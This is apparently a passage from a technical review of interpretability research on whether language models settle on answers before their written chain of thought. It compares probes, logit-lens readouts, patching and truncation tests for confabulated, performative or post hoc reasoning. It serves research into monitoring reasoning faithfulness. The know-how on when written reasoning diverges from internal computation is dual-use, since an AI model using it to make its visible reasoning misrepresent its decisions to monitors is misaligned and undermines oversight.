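| Hidden reasoning | A large jump in the readout with no change in whether the text has stated the answer | 19.9% |
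| Contradictory states | A confident readout that disagrees with the text | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches that ends without any explicit correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | A timing gap of at least two steps | 1.4% |

The types overlap heavily. Contradictory states and premature convergence have a correlation of 0.94, so the shares don't describe separate events.

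Li and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text that a model writes after settling on its answer. But their definition requires only a mismatch and a probability change of less than 0.02. Steps 4 and 5 under Readout B would nearly qualify, even though the readout is stable there because the answer never became readable. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. Some of these traces may have had a timing gap of one step, but in others the readout may have just stayed low.

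In a check of 314 traces with confabulated steps, the model's internal answer never changed during those steps. This is nearly true by definition, since the detector selects steps at which the readout hardly moves. The readings in this sample were mostly high, with a mean of 0.851, so the model does appear to have had the answer in these traces. But the sample covers only 1,704 of more than 100,000 confabulated steps.

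In a truncation test, the researchers cut traces at a confabulated step and forced an answer. The model was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same trace at a random step. This comparison favours the confabulated step, because the researchers chose the step where the correct answer had the highest probability, while a random step may come before the model has worked the answer out. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points. It was 8.0 points on logical deduction, but roughly zero on MATH-500 and GPQA. On PrOntoQA, cutting at the confabulated step was 4.5 points worse, though that could be chance.

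Donor corruption is a better test because it leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. It replaces the text of one step with an equally long piece from another question. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when the replaced step was confabulated, compared with 2.0 points for a nearby step and 2.1 for a random one. Confabulated steps seem to matter less, but the model could do without almost any single step. PrOntoQA was again the exception, with a fall of 8.8 points.

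Finally, Li and colleagues altered the component of the hidden state that points towards the answer token. In the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on ProsQA, this changed whether the answer was right in 55% of cases. However, the test used only 20 questions, and the figure comes from whichever of four intervention strengths changed the answer's probability most. A strength of 1 removes the component, while strengths of 3, 5 and 10 reverse and enlarge it. Some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. The result shows that the model uses this direction when it writes the answer, but not that an early answer steers the reasoning.

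How a model is trained also seems to affect which mismatches occur. The share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6% in Qwen2.5-32B to 37.4% in the distilled R1 model built on it, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

### How comparable the studies are

All three studies found that the final answer is often recoverable before the reasoning ends, that the text after that point often has little effect on the answer, and that this varies a great deal. Goodfire attributes most of the variation to difficulty, Scalena and colleagues to the model family, and Li and colleagues to the benchmark. Goodfire also found clear cases in which a model changed its answer during the reasoning, as did Scalena and colleagues.

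Their definitions would classify the same trace in opposite ways. Suppose one model states the right answer in its first sentence and then checks it for twenty more, while another has the right answer from the start but doesn't reveal it until its last sentence.

| Study | States the answer at once, then checks it | Has the answer at once, reveals it last |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Not performative, since the monitor can read the answer | Performative |
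| Scalena and colleagues | Almost entirely epiphenomenal, if the model needed that first sentence | Excluded if the model can answer without reasoning |
| Li and colleagues | High agreement | Low agreement |

There is reason to suspect post hoc reasoning only when a model has settled on an answer but hasn't yet written it, and Scalena and colleagues exclude most such cases. Their finding that Gemma can settle on an answer after 13% of its reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the other 87% was post hoc.

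## When results appear in controlled tasks with known steps

The benchmark studies follow only the final answer, because nobody knows which intermediate results a model needs for an ordinary exam question. In an artificial task, researchers choose the steps and their required order, so they can look for each intermediate result separately and see how adding steps changes when results first appear.

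### Chained equations

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave language models short chains of equations in which each letter stands for a single digit. They later published a revised paper with a different conclusion, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026).

The problems come in five levels, and problems at the same level differ only in their letters, digits and signs. Three worked examples in the prompt show the models how to write their chain of thought. The models got nearly every answer right. The table gives the 2024 paper's results for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B.

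| Level | Example | Steps to the answer | Probe accuracy for the answer before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 52.1% | 100% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 54.7% | 100% |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | 46.0% | 100% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

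Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 others for testing. They define the onset of a variable $v$ as

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \mid \max_{\ell}\, \mathrm{acc}(t, \ell, v) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(t, \ell, v)$ is the share of test problems on which the probe at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ gives the right value. Position 0 is the start of the chain, so a variable with a negative onset is readable before the model has written anything. Since the accuracy is a share of problems, this onset describes a whole level. It can't show that the model worked differently on one particular problem.

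In the table, the probe's accuracy before the chain begins falls sharply as the answer takes more steps. It reads one-step answers almost perfectly, two-step answers about half the time, and three-step answers a quarter of the time. Levels 2 and 3 contain the same calculation with the equations in opposite order, and their results are nearly the same, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the order. In the published version, the probe's accuracy on the three-step answer is 18.1% before the chain and 100% during it. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and partial knowledge would raise that, since A = 1 + B already rules out 0.

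The two versions disagree about intermediate results. In the 2024 version, probes could read one-step results, such as B in level 3, before the chain with at least 99% accuracy, and the team concluded that the model solves one-step subproblems before it starts writing. The published version concludes that the model computes both intermediate results and answers while writing the chain. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which re-examines this work with minimal pairs, reports the published accuracy for an intermediate result before the chain as 51% and finds that the chain doesn't use such an early value. The gap between 99% and 51% must come from a difference in the problems, prompts or probes. Whether one-step results can be read early is less certain than the effect of depth.

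There is also a reason to distrust the higher figure. A linear probe sounds too simple to do arithmetic, but it can add. Suppose a hidden state holds the two digits $x$ and $y$ separately, as two quantities. The probe can give each candidate digit $k$ the score

$$s_k = 2k(x + y) - k^2,$$

which is linear in $x$ and $y$. This equals $-(k - (x+y))^2$ plus a term that is the same for every candidate, so the highest score always goes to $k = x + y$. For 2 + 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. A near-perfect reading of B at the end of "B = 2 + 3" may therefore mean only that both digits are present there. The low readings for deeper answers are safer evidence, because a probe that could have done part of the work still failed.

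### One problem, equation by equation

The level 3 example shows where each value appears. The numbers in the first column count equations from the start of the chain.

| Equation | Text | First readable here |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | A = 1 + B | |
| −2 | B = 2 + 3 | B, in the 2024 version |
| −1 | A = ? | |
| 0 | A = 1 + B | |
| 1 | B = 2 + 3 | |
| 2 | B = 5 | B, in the published version |
| 3 | A = 1 + B | A, in the 2024 version |
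| 4 | A = 1 + 5 | |
| 5 | A = 6 | |

After equation −3, the model can't compute anything, because A depends on a value it hasn't seen. By the end of equation −2, it has everything it needs to compute A = 6. In the 2024 version, Qwen2.5-7B's value for B was readable at the last digit of that equation and the punctuation after it, but much less readable over the next three tokens, "A = ?". So if the model had computed B = 5, the value stayed at those earlier tokens, and later tokens would have to retrieve it by attention.

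The model then copies out both equations and writes B = 5. In the published version, B becomes readable at position 16 and the text states it at position 17, which is the minimum lead of one token.

In the 2024 version, the value of A became readable in equation 3, while the model was copying "A = 1 + B" for the second time. That was several tokens before the value, 6, appeared in the text two equations later. Because A became readable only after the text had given B as 5, the timing fits a model that computes one step ahead of what it writes, and it isn't a sign of post hoc reasoning.

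Level 4 adds a distractor, C, which the answer doesn't require. The worked examples never use the corresponding variable in their chains, so the model could learn to ignore it. In the 2024 version, the probes still read C before the chain in 99.1% of problems, about as often as they read B. During the chain, the figure fell to 34.5%. The figures in the published version are lower but also fall, from 43.7% before the chain to 23.7% during it. A researcher who saw only the early reading could easily have mistaken C for a step in the reasoning.

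### Replacing the early value

In the 2024 version, Kudo and colleagues also used patching to test whether the model uses the information the probes decoded. For example, the answer to the question A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, A = ? is 7. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on the same question with the 4 changed to a 3, and saved the hidden states from layer 12 upwards at the last digit and the punctuation after it. They then inserted these states into the run on the original question and let the model write its own chain of thought. In all 2,000 test problems, the model gave the answer to the altered question, which is 6 in this example. Patching the three tokens of "A = ?", where the probes had done poorly, never changed the answer.

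The model clearly needs information from those two tokens. But the two questions differ in their last digit, and the patch covers that digit, so it may have transferred the 3 rather than an already computed 5. The model could then have done the sum while writing the chain.

Next, the researchers kept the patch but forced the chain to follow the original question. The inserted states came from 2 + 3, while the written steps were B = 2 + 4, B = 6 and A = 1 + 6. The model answered 7 every time, so the written steps overrode the earlier hidden states.

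This result favours faithfulness, but the test was easy to pass. The answer to a two-step problem couldn't be read reliably before the chain began, so the model had no firm early answer to stick to. The forced text also left the model only one sum away from the answer. A harder test would use problems for which the model already has the final answer before it starts writing.

### Tasks where the answer has to wait

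Chained equations all involve the same kind of arithmetic. Xu and colleagues compared 12 tasks of very different kinds, using a readout they call Tele-Lens. It resembles the logit lens, but puts a small trained network between the hidden state and the model's output layer:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, B_\ell\, \mathrm{GeLU}(A_\ell\, h_t^{(\ell)})\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses negative values, and $B_\ell$ expands the result back to the hidden state's original size. The output matrix $W_U$ comes from the model and stays fixed. For Qwen3-32B, whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers, the readout has about 2.6 million trained values per layer. The readout can do more computation than a linear probe, so its failure to find an answer is stronger evidence that the hidden state doesn't contain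 one.

Of the twelve tasks, three require a fixed procedure, five involve maths or logic puzzles, and four mostly test knowledge or the understanding of a text. In the Cycle task, for example, the model is given a shuffled list of one-way links and has to determine whether one point leads to another. In Subsum, it has to find the largest sum of non-neighbouring numbers in a list and give the last digit of that sum. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on six of the tasks with and without a chain of thought.

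| Task | Class | Guessing | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fixed procedure | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | Fixed procedure | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| Subsum | Fixed procedure | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Maths and logic | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Knowledge and text | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge and text | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% |

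On the first three tasks, the model does no better than chance without writing, so it can hardly have the right answer before it writes. The readouts support this. On Cycle, the answer became readable only after the chain had traced the whole path or gone all the way round. On Parity, the readout for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.51 after the second-last digit to 0.94 after the last. A smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, wrote chains about an eighth as long. This should have favoured early planning, but its Parity readout jumped just as late.

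The model could have been computing at every step and still produced these flat curves. Each time the target digit appears, the count switches between even and odd. In the example that Xu and colleagues print, 18 of the 41 digits are the target, so the next digit changes the result almost half the time. Even a model that kept a perfect running count could barely predict the final parity with one digit to go. A readout of the final answer would therefore stay near 0.5 throughout, while a probe for the running count might have found a correct value at every step. Kudo and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every variable its own probe.

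The rough early signal is clearest on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Even on the easier tasks, the readout became stable only near the end of the reasoning. But the early signal differs between tasks, since Xu and colleagues' rule for skipping the chain after a confident early reading never skipped the chain on a Parity question.

They also used Tele-Lens to predict upcoming words. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the readout's top five predictions more than half the time, and accuracy fell after that. Accuracy held up further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the chain repeats one pattern. A lead of one or two tokens is therefore ordinary prediction of wording, and repetitive text can lengthen that lead.

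### The lead of a yes-or-no verdict

Zhang and colleagues found their leads of 17 to 31 tokens on arithmetic that looks no harder than the chained equations. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers is even and had it fill in five lines: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the last two, the total, "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

Their readout after token $t$, $\delta_t$, is the log-odds of "yes" over "no". To calculate it, they append each possible verdict line to the text so far and sum the log-probabilities of its tokens. Both lines start with "Verdict:", so that part cancels and $\delta_t$ depends only on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after it. Because this method forces an answer, the model may compute its preference only while processing the added "Verdict:".

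Let $w$ be the written position of the verdict, $a^*$ the verdict that the model eventually gives, and $a_t$ the one that $\delta_t$ favours. The commitment time $c$ and lead $L$ are then

$$c = \min\{\,t < w : |\delta_t| \ge 2 \text{ and } a_s = a^* \text{ for every } s \text{ from } t \text{ to } w - 1\,\}, \qquad L = w - c.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 3.0, −1.2, 0.8, 2.5, 1.4 and 4.0 at positions 1 to 6, and the model writes "yes" at position 7. At position 1, $\delta$ passes the threshold, but its sign changes afterwards. At position 3, it has the right sign but is too weak. Commitment comes at position 4, so the lead is 3 tokens. The drop to 1.4 at position 5 doesn't matter, because the definition only requires the sign to stay the same.

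Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and the words used for the verdict. They also asked a different question, whether the sum of the first two numbers is larger than the sum of the last two. The medians in the table cover runs with a correct answer, and the last column comes from a repeat experiment that controlled the output format more strictly.

| Question | Mean written position | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead in the repeat |
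|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Parity, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Parity, other verdict words | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 | 13.7 |

For parity, the typical lead of about 10 tokens is roughly the distance from the end of the line that states the total to the verdict. Once the total is written, its last digit determines the answer. The model also writes "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, which already reveals the answer, but Zhang and colleagues count the answer as written only when the verdict appears. The leads of 3.5 to 4.7 tokens in the repeat are hardly longer than the opening of the verdict line. A model that computed every line as it wrote it could produce leads like these.

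On the comparison question, by contrast, the median lead of 36 tokens is nearly the length of the whole response, so the model usually favoured its eventual verdict from the start. This makes sense because a rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, whereas a single wrong digit can change a sum's parity. The early preference was sometimes wrong, since the model answered only 84.4% of these questions correctly.

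To test whether the preference controls the verdict, the researchers steered the latest hidden state along the direction that best predicted $\delta$. At the highest strength they tried, $\delta$ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, but only by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical distance from zero of 2.58. The favoured verdict changed in 1.6% of cases, and none of the model's written verdicts changed. Such small pushes at a single position are a weak test, because the model can attend to the numbers again at any time. So far, these experiments show that the preference predicts the verdict, but they don't establish what produces it.

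### Commitment is only visible afterwards

A lead defined this way can be identified only in retrospect. To find the commitment time, researchers need to know which verdict the model eventually gave and that $\delta$ kept the same sign until then. In the example, someone watching the run at position 4 could not have distinguished that position from position 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that uses only the text so far. It stops at the first position where $|\delta|$ is at least 2 and $\delta$ has kept the same sign for three positions. On all three versions of the parity question, the rule stopped almost at once and predicted the verdict correctly 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. The model evidently starts with a confident preference that is unrelated to the numbers.

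About half of these preferences will match the final verdict by chance. If the sign never changes, a chance match counts as commitment under the definition, with a lead as long as the whole text. This may be why the mean lead for parity is so much higher than the median. Averaging backwards from a movement causes the same problem.

On the comparison question, the same rule also stopped almost immediately, but it was right 95.3% of the time, so the early preference does carry information about the outcome here. Both questions have long leads, but the early preference is much more informative on this one, so a long lead alone doesn't show how informative the preference is.

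A rule tuned on other runs can do better. In the repeat experiment, tuned rules predicted the verdict correctly in 89.5% to 100% of new runs, though the rules for parity ignored the first 65% to 75% of the text.

### Why continuing the run reveals nothing

There seems to be an easier way to find out when an answer is fixed, which is to stop the model partway, let it carry on and see whether it reaches the same answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't work if the model always writes its most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. After the question $x$ and the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_t$, the next token is

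$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_{u}\, P(u \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_t).$$

If the model restarts from the same text, it computes the same probabilities and so picks the same $r_{t+1}$. The text still matches the original, so $r_{t+2}$ is also the same, and so on to the end. The answer will therefore match from every starting point, including the first token.

The test would therefore find "commitment" at position 0 even in a model that computes each step only as it writes it. The first token determines the answer only because the procedure that follows is fixed. An informative test has to change something, such as the text (forced answering) or the hidden states (patching). Researchers could also sample many continuations from the same point, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and count how often each answer appears. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and left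 random sampling to later work.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

In the published version of their paper, Kudo and colleagues report that the model computes answers as it writes. Xu and colleagues find that precise answers appear only near the end, while Zhang and colleagues find that the model commits to an answer well before it gives its verdict. A single run could produce all three results. Suppose the question is whether 3 + 8 + 6 + 4 is even. The model writes 11, then 10, then the total 21, then "odd", then "no", and computes each only as it writes it.

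| What the researcher tracks | What the run would show |
|---|---|
| The total, with its own probe | Readable one token before the text states it |
| The final answer, along the whole text | Near chance for about three-quarters of the text, then a jump |
| The log-odds of the verdict, up to the word "no" | A lead of about 10 tokens |

The choice of target and of what counts as written thus accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

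Thresholds explain some of the remaining differences. In Kudo and colleagues' 2024 version, B in level 3 was readable before the chain in 92.2% of problems for Llama 3.1 8B and 86.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. Because the threshold is 90%, the onset falls in the question for Llama 3.1 8B and inside the chain for Llama 3.2 3B, although the readings differ by only 5.7 points. If the threshold were 50%, even Qwen2.5-7B's two-step answer in level 3, at 54.7%, would count as present before the chain. When Zhang and colleagues raise their threshold from 2 to 8, the lead shrinks from 17.4 to 13.7 tokens for parity and from 31.1 to 20.8 tokens for the comparison.

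Linear readouts can also depend on how a task is worded. Zhang and colleagues trained readouts to recover $\delta$ from hidden states, and within one version of the task their output correlated with the true value at about 0.95. When they trained a readout on two versions and tested it on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. A probe from one study could therefore miss an answer when applied to another study's prompts, and a late onset measured this way would be an artefact.

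Depth matters even apart from these differences, because it changes the result within each study, where the method stays the same. In the chained equations, each added step makes the answer less readable before the chain begins. In Xu and colleagues' tasks, the early signal is strongest where the model can already answer well without a chain and absent where it can't. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model has a useful early preference when a rough estimate is enough, but not when it needs the exact total. Goodfire's contrast between easy and hard multiple-choice questions fits this pattern.

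How many steps count as deep depends on the model. In Kudo and colleagues' 2024 version, the level 3 answer became readable at token 32 of the chain for the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 model and at token 25 for the 34-billion-parameter one. The difference between the corresponding Qwen2.5 models was only one token. All the models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. A model like GPT-6 Astra can do far longer tasks without writing, so it would probably have computed the three-step answer before its chain began. Researchers would need much deeper problems to find the point at which it has to compute as it writes.

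## Whether a readable answer is a decision

An onset shows only that a readout succeeded at some token, not that the model had reached the result by then or decided on its answer. The readout may have succeeded because the model was about to write a particular name, because it still held the numbers from the question, or because the probe had learned a shortcut. A readout can also miss information that is there.

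### What the standard controls rule out

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so that the probe trains on hidden states paired with answers from other questions. If it still beats guessing, the score must come from something other than the link between a state and its own answer, such as one answer being more common. As with Goodfire's probe, we learn little from this control about how much of the computation the probe does itself.

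Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a real task and a control task. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random label and kept it everywhere, so "dog" might always be number 17. A probe can only learn the control task by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

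| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about the language model because the network can memorise almost anything. Comparing selectivity instead of scores can also reverse a ranking. The model's first layer scored slightly higher than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Comparisons of scores between token positions could mislead in the same way.

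*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, questioning why memorisation should count against a probe and arguing that complex tasks need complex probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so control-task accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Low selectivity is therefore a warning sign, but not an exact measure of how much the probe contributed.

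*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by using position as a shortcut. One control tests for this by assigning labels by position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

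A probe can also score well by picking up information that is already in the text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for a model's decision had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.631, which is statistically indistinguishable from the early probe scores, so those scores do not establish even a weak early decision. The late score may only reflect a conclusion that the model has already written. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a written answer could match or beat probes of the hidden states.

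These controls all guard against finding a signal that isn't there, but the readout could also miss a real one. To test for this, researchers can plant a signal of known size in the hidden states and check that the readout finds it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that this check distinguishes between a signal that is absent and a readout that doesn't work.

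### The word about to be written

Suppose a model is working out which of Ana, Ben and Cara has a key. It has already ruled out Ana, and it writes, "Ben was away, so that leaves Cara." If a probe predicts "Cara" from the model's activations just before the model writes that name, it may have detected the model's decision or only the next word. Just before "Ben", the next name is Ben but the final answer is Cara, so researchers can test which of the two the probe detects.

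Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did this with puzzles called DecisionDepth. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role, so nothing on the surface identifies the answer. They took solutions that ended in the right answer and found the first wrong candidate that the model named before it had named the right one. At the token just before that name, they trained two probes of identical design, one for the next candidate named, $M$, and one for the final answer, $F$. Each probe gives candidate $k$ the score

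$$s_k = (Ux)^{\top}(V a_k),$$

where $x$ is the hidden state and $a_k$ is the model's own vector for the candidate. The trained matrices $U$ and $V$ compress each to four numbers, which leaves the probe little room to solve the puzzle itself.

The two targets need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next candidate named is always a wrong one here, so a probe that learned only to avoid the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$. The emission gap compares how far each probe beats its baseline, averaged over puzzles:

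$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}[1/(K-1)]\big] - \big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}[1/K]\big].$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697.$$

(The paper gives 0.696 because it reports medians over three training runs.) The hidden state almost always revealed the wrong candidate the model was about to name, but revealed hardly anything about its eventual answer. The gap was 0.575 for Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern also appeared before the last layer, where the state has to predict the next token. In Qwen3.5-4B, it was already there at layer 20 of 32.

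This signal can explain a late onset of the final answer. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, the probe's accuracy was at chance, 18.2%. It was 39.3% four tokens before the name, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. With a threshold of 0.5, the onset would fall within three tokens of the written position and would mark when the model chose a word. The signal could also make the onset too early. If the model writes "Could it be Cara?" halfway through and later settles on Cara, an answer probe may succeed just before the question, before the model has decided anything.

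The final-answer probe might have been too insensitive. Han and colleagues tested this by adding the right candidate's vector to the hidden states at three strengths and retraining the probe.

| Planted signal | Final answer recovered, Qwen3.5-4B | Final answer recovered, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| About one-thirtieth strength | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| One-tenth strength | 31.7% | 28.9% |
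| Full strength | 97.5% | 86.7% |

The probe would probably have detected a natural signal of one-tenth strength if it lay in the planted direction. But a model may represent its eventual answer in some other form, which the test wouldn't detect. On a public set of ordering puzzles, where the gap was 0.511, the probe didn't detect the one-tenth signal, so the low reading for the final answer is less informative there.

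### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with reasoning mode on. They used an attention probe like Goodfire's, which can draw on every token so far, and defined $M$ as the first option letter mentioned in the next 64 tokens. They examined positions where $M$ differed from the model's final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 points, while the probe for $M$ beat its baseline by only 23.0.

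The final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline even before the text had referred to any option, so an upcoming mention of an option can't explain this result. The probe also followed the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a solution while the next letter keeps changing. A predictor that gave the same letter throughout each question could score 100% on the final answer but at most 57.7% on the next letter. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show how much information the model holds about each.

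Two earlier attempts at this follow-up had failed their checks. In a related test on a distilled R1 model, a probe trained on shuffled next-letter labels scored 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Models tend to go through the options in order, so the probe could score above chance from that order alone, without using information specific to the question. The researchers drew no conclusion from that test, even though the gap was in the same direction as in the puzzles.

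The puzzle and MMLU experiments differ in model, task, token positions and type of probe, so any of these could have reversed the result. To separate the model from the task, the researchers ran both tasks on both Qwen models with the same procedure. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at layer 19, though some of its training checks had failed and the result is only exploratory. This makes it less likely that the reversal came from a difference between the models.

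The two puzzle experiments produced no usable comparison, because the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably. For Qwen3.5-4B, training error fell for only 2 of 12 probes. The Qwen3-8B probes learned essentially nothing. Their final error was between 1.80 and 1.91, no better than the error of about 1.79 from assigning every candidate the same probability.

If a probe learns its training examples but fails on new ones, that is at least weak evidence that a probe of this kind can't find the information. But if it never learns the training examples, that doesn't show the information is absent, because the fault may lie in the learning rate, the labels or the probe's design. In this case, some of the information must have been there, because the model went on to write the names. Treating the failed probes as a null result would have dated the onset too late.

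The interventions didn't settle the matter either. The researchers first tried pushing hidden states towards another candidate. In a preliminary check, pushing at the answer position changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the method. They then replaced the whole state before one wrong candidate's name with the state before another's. The next name changed to match in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without replacement. This suggests that the next name can change without the answer changing. However, the state before a name obviously contains that name, and the researchers hadn't decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none.

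### Copied digits that ordinary probes miss

The reverse error, missing information that is present, is easy to make. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin tested whether a probe at the last token of a maths question could read a digit that appears in the question, which requires copying but no calculation. Probes of the usual kind mostly failed.

Shalev Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed in just that digit. Roughly, the hidden state $h_{q,d}$ for question $q$ with digit $d$ consists of a part that depends on the question and a much smaller part $v_d$ that depends on the digit. Subtracting the average of the ten copies removes the question's part:

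$$h_{q,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{q,d'} \approx v_d - \bar v.$$

A probe trained on these differences could read the digit in questions it had never seen. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79% on average | 14–17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% |

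More training data helped, but even with 45,249 questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and 31% in Ouro-2.6B, one of the Ouro family of looped transformers. The digit's effect is small compared with the differences between questions, so an ordinary probe has trouble picking it out. A failed probe therefore can't show that the model has yet to compute something, and an onset based on the first successful probe may be far too late.

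The same experiment also casts doubt on successful readings. When Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches, the minimal-pair probe could read both the number and the colour almost perfectly at the end of the question in Ouro-1.4B. If irrelevant words leave a trace there, a probe that seems to read a sum may only be adding up traces of the digits in the question. The measured onset would then be too early, or would show when the model read the question instead of when it computed the sum.

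The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that information is present but can't decode an ordinary chain of thought. It also hasn't shown that ordinary probes miss computed values in language models. In small transformers trained on uniform problems, an ordinary probe read a computed value as well as the minimal-pair probe did. Ordinary probes are thus probably most likely to date a computation too late on benchmarks, where every question is worded differently. The risk exists even in the chained equations of Kudo and colleagues, which all share one format. At the last token of the question, their kind of probe read the first digit of a sum such as 2 + 3 only 59% of the time, so their 90% threshold would count the digit as absent even though the minimal-pair probe read it every time.

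### Copying, operation, mixing and use

Shalev Merin proposes a series of tests for whether a model has computed a value. In problems of the form $a + b - c$, for example, someone has some stickers, receives more and then uses a few. The model writes only the final answer, and the tests are meant to show whether it first computes $a + b$.

The first test, for copying, gives a linear probe only the digits, each encoded separately, and treats the probe's accuracy as the most that copying could explain. If the same type of probe is more accurate on the hidden states, the model has combined the digits in some way, though not necessarily by adding them.

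The second test changes the operation. In half of the problems a friend gives the stickers, and in the other half the friend takes them away, so the model needs $a - b$ instead. After removing the copies, Shalev Merin measured how much of the remaining variation in the hidden states each value explains. $D_+$ is the share for $a + b$ minus the share for $a - b$ on the addition problems, and $D_-$ is the reverse on the subtraction problems. In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, they were

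$$D_+ = 0.006 - 0.004 = 0.002, \qquad D_- = 0.008 - 0.001 = 0.007.$$

The average of the two $D$ values, $I$, is 0.0045. If the model represented differences more strongly than sums on every problem, this would raise one $D$ and lower the other by the same amount, leaving $I$ unchanged. The needed value explains 0.007 of the variation on average, so $I$ is about 0.64 of that (0.63 from the unrounded figures).

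A model can also mix its inputs in ways that make many functions of them readable at once. To allow for this, the third test applies the same calculation to 420 sets of artificial hidden states that contain copies and random mixtures of the inputs but no computed value. The highest ratio was 0.19, and Shalev Merin set the passing threshold at 0.30. Ouro-1.4B passed, although the value explained less than 1% of the variation. But $a + b$ also equals the answer plus $c$, so the model may have found the answer first, in which case the apparent intermediate step would be a by-product of the answer and a copy of $c$.

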